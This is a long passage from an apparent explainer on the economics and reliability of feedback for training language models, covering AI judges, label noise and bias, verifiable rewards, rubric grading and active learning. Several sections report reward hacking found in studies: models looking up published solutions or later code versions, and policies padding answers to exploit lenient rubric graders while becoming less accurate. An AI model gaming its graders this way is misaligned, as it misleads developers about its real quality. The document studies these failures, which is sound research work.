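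The theory doesn't fully explain why the curve fits so well. In the proof, a policy can gain only from answers that appeared in the comparisons, but the reward models in the experiment scored answers that weren't in their training data.

Fresh labels help more than the formula for $M$ suggests. Suppose a developer divides the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, and before each round trains a new reward model on labels for the current policy's answers. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues' formula gives a total of

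$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

In the example with $\beta$ at 0.4, training against one reward model up to a distance of 12.2 leaves no gain. Four reward models, used in turn for a quarter of that distance each, produce a gain of 6.8. If each round takes 50,000 labels, the developer has to buy 200,000. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, buying all 200,000 labels for the original model's answers instead would raise the best single-round gain by only about 6%.

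Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and the real benefit is probably smaller because later rounds have fewer faults left to fix. Christiano and colleagues have more direct evidence. When they used only labels from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. A program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up very long, repetitive rallies.

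Bista likewise recommends collecting labels repeatedly when training produces unusual answers. This is why developers such as Meta, which collected labels in 14 stages for Llama 2, keep buying them after they have a working reward model.

### Replacing the labeller

An AI judge can compare answers in place of people. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), trained some policies on human labels and others on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose language model. The judge read a prompt and two answers, wrote a short explanation and gave a probability that each answer was better. The researchers then swapped the order of the answers, ran the judge again and averaged the two results.

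At 2023 prices, using GPT-4 to compare two summaries of a post would cost about $0.06. This covers two queries, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. At Google's price for human annotation, having a person read the same post and summaries would cost $0.67, about 11 times as much.

Human evaluators then compared the trained policies with each other and with the supervised model that both had started from.

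| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled policy preferred to starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human-labelled policy preferred to starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI-labelled policy preferred to human-labelled policy | 50% | 52% |

In a third task, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-labelled policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled policy and 64% for the starting model. On these tasks, the cheaper AI labels were at least as good for training. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and adjusting for length reduced their win rates from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%.

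The judge agreed with human labels on 78% of the summary comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared this with an estimate that people agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time. But they kept only comparisons in which the human labeller was very confident, which are easier to agree on, so the 78% figure doesn't show that the judge matched people.

A much weaker judge was also useful. PaLM 2 Extra Small, the same size as the policy, agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. Evaluators still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, close to the 71% for the policy trained on the large judge's labels.

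Lee and colleagues also had the small judge grade answers from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those from the usual method 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Such a judge doesn't need retraining on the policy's latest answers, but it must be called for every answer, and the policy can still learn to exploit its biases.

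That drawback has shrunk as prices have fallen. Lambert puts the price of an AI preference label in 2026 at under a cent, and says AI-made data is far cheaper and easier to revise than human data. Human labels cost $1 to $10 each, which is more than 100 times as much as AI labels, and in some cases more than 1,000 times, up from about 11 times. At a cent per score, grading all 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek's run would have cost about $53,000, a quarter of the run's computing cost.

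AI judges' agreement with human labels has much less room to improve than their price, because human labels are unreliable. If two labellers agree 72% of the time, then under a simple model of independent errors, each is right about 83% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore agree with a single label only about 83% of the time. On subjective tasks, the best judges of 2026 may score little higher on this measure than PaLM 2 did, even if their judgment is much better.

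### Judging what the judge can't solve

An AI judge is better suited to summaries and polite conversation, where everything it needs is in the text, than to problems with a correct answer. In *HRLAIF*, a Tencent study, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to compare answers to 18,500 prompts and had people check 500 of its verdicts in each main category.

| Type of prompt | Accuracy of plain AI labels | Accuracy with the correct answer supplied |
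|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | not used |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |

On multiple-choice questions, the plain judge was right slightly less than half the time. It often couldn't identify the correct answer and tended to favour the more detailed and better-presented one.

After the policy was trained on these labels, human evaluators preferred its answers to the starting model's more often than before, but the number they found satisfactory fell by 11 out of 240, or 4.58 percentage points. The answers had improved in style but become less correct and truthful.

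To fix this, Li and colleagues gave the judge the correct answer and had it sort the policy's answers into right and wrong. Every right answer ranked above every wrong one. The judge compared the reasoning only among the right answers and left the wrong ones tied. With these labels and some extra training data on harmful requests, the share of satisfactory answers rose by 2.08 percentage points, or 5 answers out of 240. Either change could be due to chance on such a small test, but the improvement in label accuracy is too large to be explained by chance.

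Including the correct answers raised the cost of labelling nine answers to a prompt only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Human labels cost ¥6.3 per pair, or ¥227 for all 36 pairs, although the paper gives a figure of about ¥150. This comparison leaves out the cost of producing the correct answers. Many public datasets include them, and for private data, Li and colleagues suggest that people write them in advance.

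The 48% figure is for a model from the early 2020s. Current models solve such problems easily and should judge them far better. But a judge can still show the same weakness on any problem that is too hard for it, where it may rate a well-written wrong answer above a clumsy correct one.

### Noise and bias

The Manning edition of Lambert's textbook gives a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise means random errors that vary from label to label, and bias means errors that always go in the same direction.

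Suppose a padded answer deserves 6 out of 10. People's grades for it have a standard deviation of 1 and are 0.1 too high on average. An AI judge's grades have a standard deviation of 0.1 but are 0.5 too high on average. With bias $b$, standard deviation $s$ and $n$ independent grades, the typical error of the average grade is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}.$$

| Number of grades | Typical error, people | Typical error, AI judge |
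|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

One AI grade is better than one human grade, but the average of five human grades is better than any number of AI grades. A reward model averages out noise across many different answers, but not a preference for padding that runs through all of them.

The difference matters even more once training starts. *RLHF-V* (2023), which studies models that take images as input, distinguishes what people really prefer from random variation in wording and from shallow features that happen to accompany good answers. Random variation means the developer needs more labels, but shallow features are more dangerous because the policy can raise its reward by producing more of them.

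The evidence supports the rule's premise that human labels are noisy. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, single labels agreed with the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels did so 77% of the time. The model of independent errors predicts 78%, so the labellers' mistakes behaved almost like random noise. Much of the disagreement among the researchers also came from oversights or misunderstandings, since they agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

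Label noise did little lasting harm in two studies. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected just one label per comparison to cover more comparisons, and removing the less reliable labellers did not improve the reward model. When Aouad and colleagues randomly reversed a third of their labels, the true reward followed nearly the same curve as without the noise.

The claim that human labels have little bias is weaker. In Li and colleagues' test, human evaluators preferred the new policy's answers more often but found fewer of them satisfactory. Human preference labels would therefore have rewarded some of the same faults that the AI judge did. Bista also says that human raters tend to favour long answers and fluent wrong answers too much.

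A reward model can exaggerate a human bias, such as a preference for longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When an improvement made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

AI judges are mostly consistent, but the order of the options can affect their choices. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the large judge chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the small judge did so in 56%. In these cases, the large judge nearly always favoured the first position and the small judge the second. Asking in both orders largely cancels this bias.

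Averaging an AI judge's verdicts removes only some of its errors. Lee and colleagues had the judge write several explanations for the same comparison, with some randomness, and averaged the resulting verdicts. The average of sixteen verdicts agreed with people no more often than the average of four, to within 0.4 percentage points, so most of the remaining disagreement can't have been random.

Whether AI labels are more biased than human labels depends on the task. The policies trained on AI and human labels wrote summaries averaging 164 and 161 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model, so there is no sign that the AI judge was more biased toward length. In mathematics and multiple choice, GPT-3.5's bias toward good presentation made its labels nearly useless.

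### Does it help if the judge reasons first?

Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict raised its agreement with people only slightly in Lee and colleagues' tests. With a simple prompt, agreement rose by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on each of the three tasks. With a prompt that already described what makes a good answer, it rose by 0.6 points for summaries and hardly at all for dialogue.

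A small improvement in labels can have a larger effect on the trained policy. Labels made with the detailed prompt and an explanation agreed with people 1.9 points more often than labels made with the simple prompt alone. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on the better labels 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. But the reward model trained on those labels predicted human choices less accurately (74.2% compared with 77.9%), so choosing a reward model by its accuracy would have led to the worse policy.

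Reasoning doesn't help a judge much if it leads to the wrong answer. Li and colleagues' judge had to think through both answers before rating them, and it still scored 48% on multiple choice. Zeng and colleagues' judge, which marked steps, had a similar problem when its instructions left out the correct result and the definitions of good and bad steps.

AI judges in 2023 wrote a few dozen words of explanation, but the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 can write thousands. A judge that solves a problem first can compare its result with the policy's, which should let it grade problems within its ability without an answer key. It has no similar check for subjective questions, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder.

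Long reasoning also reduces the savings. If Lee and colleagues' judge had written 2,000 tokens before each verdict instead of 61, a label would have cost about $0.29, nearly half the price of a human label. Tokens are much cheaper in 2026, but a judge that writes 2,000 tokens about a 500-token answer still generates four times as much text as the policy does.

### Which human labels are still needed

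According to Lambert, models now write prompts, produce answers, label preferences and check results throughout the later stages of training. Models do much of the routine labelling that people used to do, but AI judges still depend on human judgment in ways that the price per label doesn't reflect.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, give an example of hidden dependence. Their method labels answers without any people or a prompted judge. It takes two related models, one better aligned with human preferences than the other, and scores an answer by how much more probable the better model finds it:

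$$\text{score} = \log \pi_S(y \mid x) - \log \pi_W(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_S$ is the better-aligned, or strong, model and $\pi_W$ is the weak one.

Across 221 pairs of models, the scores were more accurate when the two models differed more in alignment. When they were about equally well aligned, accuracy was close to chance (50%). Xu and colleagues recommend pairing a strong model already trained on preferences with a weak one that hasn't been. The method therefore depends on the human or AI judgments used to train the strong model.

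People are also needed to check the judge. Li and colleagues' 18,500 prompts, with 36 pairs each, gave about 666,000 comparisons. They found the judge's weakness by checking 500 pairs per category, which would cost $500 to $5,000 for each category at 2026 prices. A sample of that size measures accuracy to within about four percentage points, more than enough to distinguish 48% accuracy from 78%. Without this check, they would have seen that evaluators preferred the new policy and might have concluded that the labels were good.

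For some questions, human preference is the only standard. Lambert's examples are which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. An AI judge can predict what people would choose, but only people can check the prediction, and their tastes change.

People also differ from one another. Bista notes that judgments vary with culture, expertise and the design of the labelling form. Of 21 labellers who answered a survey in Stiennon and colleagues' project, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and the labels reflect their tastes. Stiennon and colleagues argue that where people disagree about what a model should do, the labellers should include members of the groups it will affect. If an AI judge always returns the same verdict, its labels don't show this disagreement.

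Although their results favour AI labels, Lee and colleagues still consider trained human experts the standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment, where a biased judge could cause serious harm. The expert comparisons that cost hundreds of dollars each are therefore among the hardest to replace with AI labels.

A judge that passes a human check at the start of training may fail one later. If the initial policy rarely pads its answers, a judge's bias toward padding affects few verdicts and may not show up in a sample of 500. Training then rewards padding until it becomes common, so people have to check the judge again on the new policy's answers.

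## When can a program do the scoring, and what human work remains?

An AI judge's scores only predict what people would say, so people have to keep rechecking the judge. On some tasks, a program can test the answer directly, and researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward.

The simplest verifiers compare a result with a known answer, as in the train example, or run tests on code. A typical bug-fixing task starts from a real software project in which some tests fail. The model edits the code and passes if those tests now succeed and the tests that succeeded before still do. A proof checker checks that every line of a mathematical proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

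Program checks largely remove the price and delay of human scoring, but the feedback is still sparse. For example, a proof checker can identify the first invalid line, but training usually reduces its report to a single pass or fail.

### What people build instead of judging

When a program does the scoring, the human work moves to before training. Someone has to write the task, make sure it has a solution, and write the program that grades it. If the task involves using software, someone also has to build an environment, a working copy of that software for the model to practise in.

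Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, around the start of 2026. Their examples include a copy of Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city, and a copy of Excel, where the grader compares the model's pivot table with a reference solution. People have to build these copies. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, reports that the team at Deeptune, the start-up that Mercor bought, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

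Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to the interviews, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack can cost about $300,000. One copy may support hundreds of tasks. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

The price of a task matters less if many attempts share it. Let $T$ be the price of the task, $E$ the price of its environment, $k$ the number of tasks that share the environment, $g$ the number of attempts in each training run, and $u$ the number of runs that use the task. The human cost per score is then

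$$c = \frac{T + E/k}{g \times u}.$$

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes 64 attempts at each task per run and five runs, which makes 320 scores per task. Developers sample anywhere from a few attempts per question to hundreds, according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. At 512 attempts per run, each task would need 2,560 scores over five runs and 10,240 over twenty.

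The table is based on an assumed 200 tasks per environment, with the environment's cost divided equally among them. The cheap task costs $200 plus a $100 share of a $20,000 environment, for a total of $300. The expensive task costs $2,000 plus a $1,500 share of a $300,000 environment, for a total of $3,500.

| Scores from one task | Cheap task | Expensive task |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | $0.94 | $10.94 |
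| 2,560 | $0.12 | $1.37 |
| 10,240 | $0.03 | $0.34 |

If each task is scored 320 times, an automatic score costs $1 to $10 in human work, about as much as a preference label. Automatic scoring saves much more when it replaces expert judgment. The comparisons in *GDPval* took over an hour each, which is at least $120 in wages, so even a task at the $10 end of that range would recover its cost after about 30 attempts.

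Tasks also become less useful as models improve. Interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success 73% of the time. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, and that buyers reuse such environments for future models. But the old tasks may be too easy for a stronger model, so most tasks probably won't reach the bottom row of the table. The environment stays useful longer than its tasks because people can write new ones for it.

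Generating the attempts also costs money. Erdil and colleagues expected an attempt to reach 500,000 tokens by 2026. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $7.50, so 320 attempts cost $2,400. They argue that a developer who spends this much on computing shouldn't economise on the task. In August 2025, they predicted that task prices would reach a few thousand dollars within a year. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard five months later were lower.

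The three work for Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks. Expensive computing is a reason to avoid bad tasks, but it doesn't mean that good tasks have to be expensive, since DeepSeek used existing competition problems, which are cheap. The $7.50 figure may also be too high, because it is a retail price. Another estimate from 2025 put the cost of an attempt at $0.10 to $1.

Suppliers told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them. A supplier has to check that contractors verified their tasks and didn't simply have a language model write them. One founder said this quality control kept the company from selling more.

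### When the check is wrong

A verifier that expects "145" minutes may reject the equivalent answer "2 hours 25 minutes". Tests that call a function by a particular name reject a correct program that uses another name. Tests also accept a faulty program when none of them triggers the bug. If a bug affects 20% of possible inputs and the test inputs are random, five tests all miss it 33% of the time and fifteen miss it 3.5% of the time. Real test sets can be this small. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) gives a minimum of five tests per problem for the data behind one coding model, DeepCoder-14B, and a maximum of fifteen for another, INTELLECT-3.

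Let $f$ be the share of wrong answers that pass and $m$ the share of right answers that fail. A right answer then earns $1-m$ on average and a wrong one earns $f$, so the difference that drives learning shrinks from 1 to

$$1 - m - f.$$

With $f$ at 2% and $m$ at 10%, the difference is 0.88, and training still favours right answers. But on hard tasks, even a small $f$ matters. If the model is right 2% of the time, 1.8% of all attempts are right answers that pass and 1.96% are wrong answers that pass. More than half of the passing answers are then wrong, so the developer needs many more attempts to see which behaviour works.

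These figures assume that errors are random. Errors that follow a pattern do more harm because the policy can learn the pattern. In Barber and Denain's examples, a model looks up a published solution, or opens a later version of the software project that already contains the fix. Such tricks, known as reward hacking, earn the full score every time and work on many tasks.

Loopholes in the scoring program are most harmful when a task cannot be solved as intended, because training can then reward only tricks. A pass rate of zero may mean that a task is very hard or that it is broken. One founder's remedy is to have a second person solve the task without help before anyone uses it.

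Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. The first version of a grader rarely resists reward hacking, so builders go through many rounds of finding and closing loopholes. This takes skilled human work that is not apparent from the price per score.

A flawless test can still leave out something that matters. Many programs may pass the same tests, but some will be much easier to maintain than others, which tests rarely measure. For medical advice or a business plan, there may be no test at all.

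### Rubrics, for answers no program can check

A rubric breaks the quality of an answer into yes-or-no criteria. People or a language model write the criteria for each prompt, and an AI judge marks them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion and an exact check.

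One of their medical prompts is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

The table paraphrases the rubric and applies it to two invented answers, using the weights Gunjal and colleagues used for each class of criterion. The long answer works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq. The short one recommends 150 mEq and explains why, without a calculation.

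| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, unsafe dose | Short answer, safe dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why to correct only part at first | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the steps to 780, then the lower dose | 0.7 | half met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | not met |
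| Reads the base deficit as severe and a reason for caution | 0.3 | half met | not met |
| Warns against correcting too fast | 0.9 | not met | met |

The weights add up to 5.3, so the safe answer's score of 2.6 gives a reward of 0.49. A strict judge gives the unsafe answer a score of 1.7, for a reward of 0.32. A lenient judge who accepts the two half-met criteria gives it 2.7, for a reward of 0.51, and training would then favour the unsafe dose.

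Like the milestones for the integer problem, rubrics help with sparse feedback by giving different scores to answers that all fall short.

The judge costs little to run compared with the criteria it applies. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on part of a set of 402 prompts. Experts had written or checked the criteria for each prompt, an average of 7.44. Marking the answers for all 50 updates cost about $12. The whole set has about 3,000 criteria, which even at $1 each would cost $3,000, or 250 times as much as the marking. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the prompts and then declined.

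### Who should write the rubric?

Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of reward on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 of the prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge gives one grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
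| Same, with a reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

AI-written rubrics did as well as human-written ones if the model that wrote them had a reference answer. An expert could therefore write one good answer and leave the criteria to a model. Showing the reference answer to a judge who gave a single grade raised the score by 7.8 points, about as much as the 8.1-point gain from a rubric without the reference answer.

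The best results came from having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall grade, instead of adding up the weights. This method also beat plain grading by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench gains are less certain. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main tests, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well.

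### How rubric scores come apart from quality

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured those mistakes by comparing several AI graders' verdicts with the majority verdict of a panel of three stronger models from different developers. The best graders disagreed with the panel on 7% to 8% of criteria, and they wrongly gave credit somewhat more often than they wrongly withheld it. GPT-4o-mini disagreed on 17% of criteria in medicine and 24% in science, mostly by giving undeserved credit. The weakest grader gave undeserved credit in about a third of its verdicts.

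They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. At regular intervals, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising long after the panel's had levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate and more expensive grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

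The grader's mistakes resembled the lenient marking in the bicarbonate example. In about a third, the grader gave credit for a criterion that the answer only partly met. In another third, it credited a claim that it could infer but that the answer never made. In most of the rest, it accepted an answer that was on the right topic but lacked the required point. Both graders made the same mix of mistakes, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would presumably prevent some of these mistakes.

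Even with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, medical training produced answers that did better on the rubric but worse overall. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

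Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the balance of criteria in the rubrics. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only about 9% was for checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead. A policy that keeps adding material will meet more of the criteria, and some of what it adds will be false. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training on rubrics with a different balance.

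Adding criteria for what to avoid may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed theirs, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that language models write such criteria badly because writing them well requires anticipating the policy's most likely mistakes. People who have read the policy's latest answers could write better ones.

The panel consists of AI models, which may share faults such as a preference for particular styles. On individual criteria, they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but nobody asked people to confirm the preference for the original model. The panel is also expensive to run throughout training.

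Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely the model would be to write those answers without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric's criteria, this difference shrinks. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, near the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

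### Checking every step with a program

Programs can also run exact checks on the steps within a task. Bhat's Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards splits work such as customer service among small components. One lists the subtasks in a request, another puts them in order, and a third chooses the function to call. Each component has a contract, a rule that its output must satisfy. For the ordering component, a program checks that every subtask appears exactly once and comes after the subtasks it depends on. A broken contract shows which component failed, so the feedback is dense even though nobody has labelled the steps.

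The method doesn't change the main model's weights. It searches for a good arrangement of components, using about 100 examples with known correct outputs:

1. It starts from the type of output required, such as a list of function calls.
2. It finds the components that can produce this type and works out what input they need.
3. It repeats this, layer by layer, until the original request can supply the input.
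4. It runs the candidate arrangements, compares their final outputs with the correct ones and keeps the best.

Between searches, it can retrain the components that broke their contracts.

With this system around it, the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B improved from 48.8% to 85.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and from 23.1% to 91.2% on simulated telecom support. On average, Bhat's reference system scored 27.8 points higher than published models trained by reinforcement learning.

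Much of this may have little to do with step checks. The components are also language models, and the one that writes formal code has 27 billion parameters. In the arrangement that Bhat prints in full, that component produces the code. This would explain why systems built around five models, ranging from 12 billion to 975 billion parameters, all scored between 77.5% and 85.0% on programming.

Bhat also replaced the guided search with random choices among arrangements whose types fitted together. The median arrangement then solved 17.5% of the test material instead of 65.6%, which shows that the guided search works. But both versions kept the same type rules and contracts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the step checks add to a check on the final output.

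A person still has to design the components and write a contract for each. Even then, a list of subtasks can satisfy every rule and still miss what the customer wanted. Bhat makes no claim about summaries or open-ended writing, where intermediate steps can't be checked exactly.

### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

If training on checkable tasks also improved a model's essays, business plans and research ideas, developers would need far fewer rubrics and human labels for those. People who think AI companies could spend much less on human data believe skills do carry over fairly well, and they cite progress in mathematics and computer security. They concede that this may require labels in some fields, but think models can increasingly supply those themselves.

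Mathematics and security are weak evidence for transfer to open-ended work, because programs can check so much in both. Hou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics also helped with other reasoning tasks, but this evidence has the same weakness. One of those tasks, for example, was a multiple-choice test, which also has exact answers.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their project CRUX tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The project tests the kind of work in dispute, but writing a publishable paper is hard, and a rejection doesn't show whether the agents had improved. Kapoor and colleagues describe these as first results and plan to repeat the tests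 with newer models.

Both sides could be right. If training raises a model's score from 50 to 90 on checkable work and from 50 to 60 on open-ended work, skills have carried over, but the gap between the two scores has grown from 0 to 30 points.

Developers' purchases suggest that transfer between tasks is limited. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that the skills they teach don't transfer as well to other abilities. Demand is growing for tasks that copy office work directly, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Developers would have less reason to pay for copies of workplace software such as Slack if practice on mathematics were enough. 茄子 reports that Mercor, which sells both human judgments and environments, considers human experts irreplaceable in complex, high-risk fields such as law.

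In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says one thing to watch for is generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks. A direct test would be to train a model only on tasks a program can score, then have experts blindly compare its open-ended work from before and after that training. Each comparison might take an expert an hour, but a few hundred comparisons would be enough to detect a large effect.

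## How should a limited budget of human effort be spent?

A few hundred expert comparisons can cost as much as several million AI labels, so a developer with a small budget for human feedback has to choose carefully what to ask people. One easy way to save money is to ask labellers for more feedback on material they still have in mind.

### Ranking several answers after one reading

A labeller who ranks $K$ answers picks one of $K! = K \times (K-1) \times \dots \times 1$ possible orders, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits.

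The time estimates in the table are based on the book-summary project, where reading a passage took 2.5 minutes and judging two summaries took another 1.5. Each further answer is assumed to add 0.75 minutes.

| Answers ranked | Pairs | Maximum bits | Minutes | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 9.25 | 2.0 |

The times for four and nine answers are optimistic, because a labeller sorting nine answers has to keep going back to earlier ones.

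Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs but only 18.5 bits of information, because some comparisons follow from others, as in the book-summary project. One mistake can also affect several pairs. If a labeller misreads the prompt and ranks the worst answer first, all eight pairs that include that answer are wrong.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank $K$ answers per prompt, with $K$ between four and nine. When they shuffled the resulting pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, since each answer could contribute to as many as $K-1$ separate updates. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update and averaging them. Lambert explains that averaging also keeps prompts with many answers from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four.

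Real rankings carry much less information than the maximum. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), hired labellers picked the best of four answers, so each label could carry up to 2 bits. They made the same choice as the researchers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with 25% by chance. If their other choices were spread evenly over the remaining answers, each label carried only 0.06 to 0.15 bits about what the researchers would have chosen. The researchers themselves agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, partly because many of the answers were similar.

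Ranking is most useful when the prompt takes a long time to read and the answers differ clearly. It can't replace variety in the prompts, because ranking nine answers to one prompt still shows what people want in only one situation. Variety among labellers may matter less. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers on the project.

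### Choosing which answers to ask about

Active learning means using what a model has learned so far to choose the next items to label. In the PRM800K simulation, choosing convincing wrong answers made each label as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen answers.

When a reward model gives each of two answers a 50% chance of winning, the answers may be equally good, or the model may not have learned enough to tell them apart. A human label is more informative in the second case, so the obvious rule of asking about pairs at 50% can waste labels on ties. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by attaching 100 small prediction networks, each with a different random start, to one reward model. If all 100 give the first answer a 50% chance, the label is close to a coin toss and provides almost no information. If half give it 90% and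 half give it 10%, the label provides about 0.53 bits of information about which half is right.

A system built at Google DeepMind generates 16 answers to each prompt and requests human feedback on the pair on which its networks disagree most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

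With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary training that used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels would match ordinary training with a billion, but this projection extends a fitted curve far beyond the data. The experiments also used a reward model trained on real human feedback in place of human labellers. Its labels contained random errors, but not those caused by fatigue, misread instructions or standards that changed partway through.

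The method also needs labels quickly, because it updates both models after every 64 labels. Collecting 20,000 labels takes about 312 rounds, which would last six years if each round's labels arrived a week apart. With 64 people always on duty, each taking four minutes per label, it would take about 21 hours.

Much of the saving may come from labelling fresh answers, because the ordinary method collected all of its labels on the starting model's answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection using fresh answers for both, and found that active selection did no better. The comparison used online DPO (direct preference optimisation), which needs no separate reward model. Active selection made each cycle take about 20 times as long. It clearly helped only with a small model that sometimes collapsed during training. With two of the judges,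 random selection lowered that model's scores on general tests by an average of 10 to 12 points, while active selection barely lowered them.

This doesn't refute the DeepMind result, because Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They chose prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, but that unpredictability may reflect variety in wording more than uncertainty about quality. They also used automatic judges, whose labels cost so little that the extra computing is harder to justify than it would be if each label took an expert an hour.

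The best pairs to label also depend on how the developer will use the labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 models answer each prompt and compared several ways of choosing two of the answers for an AI judge. The table shows improvements over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the pair was chosen | Average of four tests after DPO | Reward model test |
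|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always the same large and small Qwen model, no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Training the policy directly on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large predicted gap between the two responses worked better than training it on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the results of training on the full dataset.

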